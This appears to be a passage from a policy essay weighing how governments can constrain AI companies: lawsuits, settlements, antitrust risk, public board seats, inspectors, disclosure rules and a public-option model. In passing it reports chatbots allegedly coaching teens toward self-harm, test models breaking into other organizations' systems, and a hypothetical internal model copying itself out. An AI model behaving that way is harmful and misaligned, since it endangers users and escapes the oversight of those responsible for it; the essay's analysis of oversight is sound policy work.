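Families sued AI companies over harm to children before most states did. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. On September 5 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board about the danger to children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The attorneys general were still deciding whether to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, so the board had good reason to take the letter seriously. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month, and its October agreement with California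 commits it to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten claims include negligence and selling a defective product, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others.

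OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida sued and two months before the other eight states did. It has stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sex. Florida's suit may have sped up the launch, but OpenAI had already been adding protections for a year. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may concern events before the launch, which could weaken the later suits. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

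Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities, made a larger change in November 2025, when it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats. Several states had begun investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, but none sued it until Kentucky did in January 2026.

The states still wanted binding terms. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they pointed out that the ban applied only to users the company had correctly identified as minors, and that a new owner could reverse it. The two sides could not agree, and the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address children's safety and users' privacy.

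A bankrupt company can't pay large fines, but a judge has to approve the sale of its business, so the states still have some leverage. In November Oregon obtained an independent monitor to review the proposed sale of Character AI users' data. It then challenged an auction planned for December 1. The sale would include private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and its terms would not require the buyer to protect them (Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026)).

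The states suing OpenAI may hope for a settlement like the one Meta accepted in August 2026. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to end claims that Facebook and Instagram had harmed children. It also agreed to set default time limits for young users and to switch off features such as "like" counts. The deal needs court approval, Ortutay, Chan and Huamani reported in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*. The payments average at most $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue, so the design changes may matter more to the company.

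Meta will pay the full settlement amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. This gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. A similar term in an AI settlement could reduce the risk that teenagers move to a chatbot with fewer protections.

### Pirated books and a 23% stake

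Governments also influence companies through private lawsuits. Lawmakers decide who may sue and for how much, and courts let a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position through a class action.

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training itself was legal, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. Alsup then allowed a class action, which eventually covered about 480,000 works. For willful copying, the law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so Anthropic could have owed from about $360 million to $72 billion.

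Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The payment was more than a tenth of the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised from investors. The company also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to retrain Claude or stop selling it. It had already begun buying printed books and scanning them. The settlement gives other developers a strong reason to do the same, but it doesn't give authors a say in whether AI companies train on purchased books.

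Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from the internet for a facial recognition service, could not afford a payment like that. People whose faces were in its database sued, mostly under an Illinois law on biometric data. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. They will be paid if Clearview is sold or goes public. A court-appointed official can instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement, or sell the stake.

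The stake in Clearview lets victims collect from a company with little cash, much as a stock tax would. But it gives them no control over the company, and they will receive more if its business grows. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the settlement, partly because it did not change how Clearview operates.

An earlier case against Clearview changed the company's practices much more. In 2022 Clearview settled with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses in the United States, or to any Illinois police force for five years. The plaintiffs received no damages.

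### The lawsuit over slowing AI

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and customers who win such a suit can collect three times their losses.

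The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors is not enough, since each may have decided independently. Executives are also generally free to ask the government for new laws, even together. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. The subscribers may argue that the request shows he knew such talks were risky, but it also suggests that he was waiting for permission.

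Even a weak case could discourage useful cooperation. Suppose three companies find that their next models can attack power grids, and each would delay release by three months if the others did. After such a case, their lawyers may advise them not to discuss a delay, and each may release its model for fear that the others will.

In a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would only partly protect the companies, because customers could still sue over an agreement the Justice Department had said it wouldn't challenge. A law requiring all three companies to wait would protect them better, since they would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.

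### Slow cases and selective targets

Meta's settlement came nearly three years after the states sued, and only after a trial had begun. An AI company can release several generations of models in that time. By the time a judge rules on how OpenAI tested its models in July 2026, the company may be using quite different methods. A general order to monitor all its tests would remain useful longer than a detailed one about a particular test.

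Lawsuits also usually begin after someone has been hurt. The threat of having to pay can prevent harm, but no company can pay more than it has. If a model from a company worth $1 trillion caused $3 trillion of damage, the company could compensate the victims for at most a third of their losses. Its owners would also have too little reason to prevent the disaster, because they could lose at most $1 trillion. Insurance requirements could help with smaller accidents, but insurers are unlikely to cover a disaster of that size.

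A legal claim also limits what officials can ask for. Consumer protection law works well against false promises, but it is less useful against a company that honestly describes a dangerous model. The charity terms depended on OpenAI's unusual history and on its need to restructure quickly. Google and SpaceX are not controlled by charities, so no attorney general could demand the same terms from them.

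Officials choose whom to sue, and most state attorneys general are elected and benefit from the publicity of suing a famous company. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But Bonta is a Democrat, and both parties joined the Character.AI filing, so hostility from one party doesn't explain the pressure on AI companies.

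OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out has some basis. Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, and California has not sued either company over it. California could have an innocent reason, since OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious and states can't pursue every case at once. OpenAI can also raise its objections in court, and California will have to produce evidence for its claims if the case goes to trial.

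## Is a board seat needed?

A lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt, while a government director could object to a plan before the company carries it out. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect public owners to provide this early warning, though they want public ownership to add to regulation, not replace it. A seat is therefore worth its drawbacks only if it gives officials something they couldn't get from rules, contracts, taxes and lawsuits.

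The argument that it does depends on five claims:

1. AI companies make some harmful decisions in private, before they break any law.
2. Outsiders find out too late to prevent the harm.
3. A government director would find out in time.
4. The director could change the decision.
5. Lobbying by AI companies blocks the laws that would otherwise solve the problem.

All five have to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance.

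### Private decisions that break no law

OpenAI made a dangerous decision in private in July 2026, when it resumed its cybersecurity tests despite two warnings. Its models attacked Hugging Face shortly afterward. Until they broke into another company's computers, it would have been hard to name a safety law that OpenAI had violated.

Nolan would answer that Congress should pass such a law. Congress wouldn't have to predict the exact accident, because a general duty to contain dangerous models would have covered the decision to resume testing. But managers can convince themselves that they are being careful, and a director could challenge them at the time, while a court would probably judge that only after something had gone wrong.

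Officials already learn a lot about public releases in advance because they can examine models under the voluntary framework. They know much less about what happens inside the companies, as OpenAI's undisclosed testing incidents show. The claim that outsiders find out too late is therefore much stronger for companies' internal use of models than for public releases.

### What a director would know and could change

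A director can read the company's records but has to know which ones to ask for. If OpenAI's board had met every six weeks, the chance of a meeting in the ten days between the first warning and the new tests would have been about one in four, and managers might not have put the tests on the agenda.

Congress could solve the timing problem by requiring companies to alert the government's director to every serious incident within a day. But the same alert could go to a safety agency, whose experts could interpret it and wouldn't owe the company a director's duty of confidentiality.

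Even a well-informed director might be outvoted. On a nine-member board, the government's vote decides the result only when the other eight directors split four to four. If each of them voted yes or no at random, that would happen 27% of the time, and real boards are usually far less divided.

A government director might have more influence than one vote would give. American Action Forum warns that fear of government retaliation could make the other directors change their positions. This is plausible, because the government can cancel contracts or order a model offline. But this influence would come from powers that officials can use without a seat.

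The Sanders bill could give the public's fund half or more of the seats on a company's board, so the fund's directors might win votes without relying on fear. If they held a majority, they could also forbid things that Congress had deliberately left legal, and the company would have no published rule to consult or challenge in court.

### Lobbying against laws and against seats

AI companies have fought hard against some safety laws. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. In *Veto of SB 1047*, the Future of Life Institute, which had itself campaigned for the bill, blamed "furious lobbying". Legislators weakened SB 53 before California passed it a year later. Amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for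 large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

But lobbying hasn't stopped every law. The National Law Review reported that New York's RAISE Act passed both chambers with strong bipartisan support. Illinois now requires the kind of outside audits that California dropped. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes other state measures, including a New York law on AI in advertising.

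Supporters of board seats also face lobbying, because compulsory seats need a law too. Companies would probably fight harder to keep half of their shares than to avoid a reporting rule. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the plan and neither were the heads of the other major companies. Some politicians who might accept a public fund don't want the control that would come with it. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that he opposed "big government owning Big Tech" but was more open to a sovereign wealth fund.

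Supporters can reply that they would need to win in Congress only once, because after the seats were created, public directors could respond to new dangers without another law. That is an advantage over a narrow safety rule, but Congress could get the same flexibility by giving a regulator broad powers.

### The tools Washington already has

Nolan thinks taxes and laws are enough. He says a government that can write the rules for a company doesn't need to collect shares so that it can argue in the boardroom.

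Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right policy group, expects Washington to rely on less formal methods. Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like* lists procurement rules, military contracts, export controls, security designations and public pressure. Hammond thinks this is much more likely than buying the companies, which would be very expensive and might damage them. But he sees a plausible case for a public fund that shares in the profits from AI.

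The 2026 orders and requests support Hammond's prediction. Officials took Fable offline within hours and delayed GPT-5.6, though the government owned no shares in either developer. These cases don't show that officials use this power well. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) want Congress to stop agencies from using export controls, procurement or informal pressure to favor particular companies. If Congress did that without passing a safety law, a board seat would become more useful.

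Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the Fable order is a reason for companies to support the stock tax, because a published law would be more predictable than sudden demands from officials. But the Sanders bill wouldn't take away the Commerce Department's powers, so a company with public directors on its board could still have to withdraw a model overnight.

Nolan would counter corporate lobbying with unions, because they can resist managers even when the government won't. He would also consider reserving board seats for workers, as Germany does. Workers could be better than government directors at noticing danger, since engineers often see a bad test result first. But many employees of frontier AI companies own shares in them, and most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023. Employees might still object to a dangerous release, but officials couldn't count on it.

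### How ownership weakens a regulator

An owner-regulator conflict like the one Norway has with Equinor could develop in AI like this:

1. The government receives shares in AI companies and promises voters money from them.
2. A regulator proposes a safety rule that would reduce the companies' profits.
3. Their share prices fall, and so does the value of the public's stake.
4. Politicians who promised the payments press the regulator to weaken or postpone the rule.
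5. The companies learn to fight rules by telling voters what they would lose.

Under the Sanders bill, a rule that reduced the value of every company in the fund by 10% would eventually cut the yearly payment by about $100 a person. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that presidents would push hardest for good results just before an election, even if the companies had to make short-sighted decisions. Past regulators of airlines and railroads also wanted their industries to do well, but those regulators didn't owe every voter a regular payment.

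Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier expect a public fund to want growth as much as private investors do. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double too, so its managers would have a reason to support chip sales at home and abroad. Like Bearer-Friend and Polcz, they think AI executives who offer shares expect favorable policies in return. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) similarly suggests that a stake of 1% to 5% could serve the companies as "political insurance" and might cost them less than an antitrust case or a forced breakup.

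Competitors without a government shareholder could also suffer. Senator Tim Kaine told Chalfant that companies already worry about losing Pentagon contracts to rivals that the department partly owns. If the government owned the same share of every AI company, it would have less reason to favor one over another. But it could then profit if they all raised prices.

The bailout of General Motors and Chrysler is an example of political pressure on companies with a government shareholder. After the Treasury took shares in both, politicians lobbied over which factories and dealerships would close, as Huddleston and DeHaven recount. In 2009, Representative Barney Frank persuaded General Motors to keep a parts warehouse in Massachusetts open for longer.

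One reply to these worries is that the government already shares in every profitable company's earnings. Avi-Yonah describes the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21% corporate tax works like a partnership, because the government receives more when a company does well. At that rate, a company with a taxable profit of $10 billion would owe $2.1 billion.

| Public's stake | Tax | Public's share of what is left | Total |
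|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.1 billion | $0 | $2.1 billion |
| 5% | $2.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $2.1 billion | $3.95 billion | $6.05 billion |

A 5% stake increases the government's interest in the company's profits by less than a fifth, while a 50% stake nearly triples it. Baker's comparison is therefore reassuring about small stakes but not about the Sanders bill. Even a small stake may affect officials more than the table suggests, because they can check the stake's market value every day.

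Regulators can also be lenient with a company without owning any of it. In late 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run for several weeks past the date by which it had wanted an inspection. Workers later found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

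### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

An independent commission, like the one in the Sanders bill, would separate the people who vote the public's shares from those who regulate the companies. Kalash also wants a separate fund to hold any shares, so that departments that regulate or buy AI don't own them. This would remove the regulator's direct interest in the share price. But the president and Congress would still care about the payments to voters, and they appoint the regulators and set their budgets.

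Avi-Yonah thinks the need for Congress to pass a law partly reduces the conflict. But a law would do little to protect the regulator, because members of Congress could also claim credit for the payments.

Another remedy is to give the public only a passive stake, though officials would still profit when the share price rose. Kalash would limit or suspend the public's votes and either avoid board seats or give them to independent people with a narrow financial mandate. This suits a fund meant to make money. But it removes the safety argument for a board seat, because such a director could question the company's debts but would have no mandate to delay a profitable model.

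Kalash would also ban favored treatment. A partly public company would get no protection from antitrust law, liability or safety rules and no advantage in bidding for government contracts. The U.S. Senate bill would also bar the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. A ban works best on favors that leave a record, such as a contract. If a regulator decides not to open an investigation, there may be nothing for a court to examine. Congress could require agencies to publish their reasons for dropping a case against a company the public partly owns, though it would be harder to make them explain why they never opened one.

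### Who decides what a model tells people

Unlike the products of most companies with government shareholders, such as cars, oil or steel, AI models answer questions about politics, history and the government itself. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that officials with a large stake in an AI company could limit its model's criticism of the government or make some information harder to find.

Courts would struggle to stop the government from using a board seat to suppress speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a vote by a company's directors looks like an ordinary business decision, and outsiders might never learn that the government's director had proposed it.

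The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court decided that the passenger railroad Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, because Congress had created it to pursue public goals and the government had a permanent right to appoint most of its directors. An AI company with one or two government directors probably wouldn't meet that test. Officials could therefore influence its AI's answers from inside the company, and the company wouldn't have to respect its users' free speech rights.

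Bearer-Friend and Polcz hope that public directors would push companies to reduce racial and other discrimination by their models, but a later president could appoint directors who reverse those changes.

A stake could also give officials access to what people type into chatbots. Huddleston and DeHaven ask whether the government might use a stake to obtain personal data that it couldn't otherwise get. Reading a critic's private chats would not be a proper use of a director's right to company records, but a law creating public seats should still explicitly forbid this, because many people tell chatbots things they would never tell an official.

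### Five hard cases

| | Board seat | Rule or order | Contract | Tax | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky public release** | One vote to delay it | Can block it | Can require testing from suppliers | Too weak or too blunt | Usually too late |
| **Secret internal use of a powerful model** | May reveal it, with one vote to stop it | Can require reports and inspections | Can require reports from suppliers | Little effect | Possible only after someone finds out |
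| **Refusal of military work** | One vote, probably with recusal | Can compel some orders, on uncertain legal grounds | Can offer better terms or go to a rival | Little effect | Little effect |
| **Mass replacement of workers** | Little effect on other employers | Can require notice and severance pay | Can protect jobs only on public contracts | Can pay for support and retraining | Little effect |
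| **Political bias in answers** | Could reduce it or introduce it | Can require disclosure, but not a viewpoint | Can set terms for what the government buys | Can't lawfully target a viewpoint | Can punish false claims of neutrality |

When a company wants to release a risky model, a board seat and a rule differ mainly in what happens when people disagree. With a seat, the model goes on sale unless the government's director can win over a majority of the board. The AI strategist Charles Jennings, whom Ufberg interviewed, wants a system closer to the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. Companies would still own and sell their models, but they would first have to convince a group of experts that the most powerful ones were safe. This gives safety more weight than a seat does, but a slow or overcautious agency could keep useful models off the market for months.

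A board seat would probably not help the Pentagon on military work when it most wanted that help, because a government director might have to stay out of the vote. In the dispute over Claude, a government that controlled a majority of the board could have accepted the Pentagon's terms itself, but then the company could not have refused them. It was simpler for the Pentagon to turn to OpenAI and Google, which were willing to supply what it wanted.

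AI companies' boards have little control over most layoffs. If a bank uses a model to replace 5,000 call-center workers, the bank makes that decision. A director at the AI company could propose refusing the sale, but the bank would probably buy from a competitor. Laws and taxes can apply to the bank as well as the developer. Federal law already requires many large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and Congress could add severance pay or retraining. Publicly owned shares could help pay for that support even without voting rights.

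Disclosure is a safer way to address political bias than government control. If companies publish the instructions they give their models, outsiders can look for bias and customers can switch to a rival. Neutrality terms in government contracts are also less intrusive than having the government change the answers everyone gets.

### A powerful model that never leaves the company

A board seat is most likely to add something when a company keeps a powerful model to itself. Suppose a company finishes a model in March but plans to sell it in September. In the meantime, thousands of copies write the company's software, run experiments and help design the next model. A copy might escape, or managers might use the model to gain an advantage that outsiders couldn't see. A review just before the September release would come six months after these risks began, too late to prevent them.

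| | How the government would hear | What could stop the use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Board seat** | Board papers and questions to managers | A majority vote | Managers decide what most papers contain |
| **Mandatory disclosure** | Reports from the company | An agency order, if the law allows one | The company can delay or read the rule narrowly |
| **Resident inspectors** | Daily access to staff, tests and logs | An agency order, if the law allows one | Inspectors can miss problems or grow too friendly |
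| **Whistleblower protection** | An employee's report | An agency order, if the law allows one | Somebody has to take the risk |

Mandatory disclosure would cost the government the least of these options, and Congress could apply it to every frontier AI company at once. A good rule would require companies to report when they start using a model internally, as well as when something goes wrong. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the European Commission's nonbinding guidelines already treat a model copying itself out of a secure system as an example of a serious breach. But a company that wants to hide an incident can leave it out of its reports.

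Government inspectors could monitor AI companies without a board seat. At least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at every operating American nuclear plant, and the commission normally moves them after no more than seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Inspectors at an AI company would need to see which models were running, what the models had permission to do and which tests they had failed. Placing ten inspectors at each of five companies, at $500,000 a person, would cost $25 million a year. That is more than CAISI's operating budget, but a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on computing.

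Inspectors also create a security risk, because a spy or a careless official among them could leak a company's most valuable secrets. And they can miss a danger even when they are on site. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors while acid was eating through its reactor lid.

Whistleblowers may know about a problem before any inspector does. California already protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger. But the right to sue over retaliation does little to reassure someone who could lose a career and millions of dollars in shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. If California paid whistleblowers 30% of its maximum $1 million fine for a safety violation, they would get $300,000, far less than many AI researchers make in a year. A rewards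 program would therefore need larger fines or a separate source of money.

These three methods support one another, since a company is less likely to file a false report if an inspector or an employee might expose it. The government would also learn more from them than from a director. Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to end decisions made "behind closed doors", as his office puts it, but his bill would keep most of what happened in the boardroom secret. Even the commission's yearly public report on its work in boardrooms could not include important information that the company had not made public.

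A director would still have one advantage over an inspector, which is hearing what the company plans to do before its engineers start. If managers proposed using half of the company's computing power on AI that improves itself, the board might discuss the proposal months before anyone built the system. The government could get the same warning from a board observer or from a rule requiring companies to report such plans. A director's vote would matter only if the other directors were evenly divided and no regulator could stop the project.

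### A public option

Sanders and Schneier would rather the government compete with AI companies than own part of them. Their "AI Public Option" is a model that public institutions would build and run under democratic control. The name comes from proposals for a government health insurance plan that would compete with private ones. Private AI companies would have to match the public model's standards or risk losing customers to it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz distinguish this from their own plan, in which the public would co-own AI companies with private investors.

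Switzerland has already built such a model, Apertus, which researchers at public universities released in 2025. They trained it on a publicly owned supercomputer that runs on renewable energy. Sanders and Schneier concede that it can't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance, but they rate it far ahead on transparency and on compliance with European rules, including those on copyright.

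A public model wouldn't stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model or using one in secret. It would help more against political bias, because people who distrusted one company's answers could compare them with those of a model whose training data and methods were public. Officials might try to influence the public model too, but outsiders could check the published data and methods for signs of that, and nobody would have to use the model.

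The public option could also give the government more leverage as a buyer, because an agency with a good public model could more credibly threaten to end a private contract. The engineers who built the public model would learn how to test such systems, and some might later become inspectors. But the model would have to be good enough for agencies to use. Keeping it near the frontier would probably cost billions of dollars a year, though a cheaper model could handle routine work like summarizing documents.

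According to AInauten, Sanders and Schneier later went further and argued that the United States should nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. Investors have not rejected Anthropic, whose shares they bought in November.

Kalash suggests that the government could get public benefits from private companies without owning them or building a rival. When it gives a company public computing power, research grants or help with energy, it could ask for something in return, such as safety testing, access for outside researchers or cheap computing for universities. The government would have the most leverage before it gave the help. It would have much less leverage over a company that could pay for its own data centers and power.
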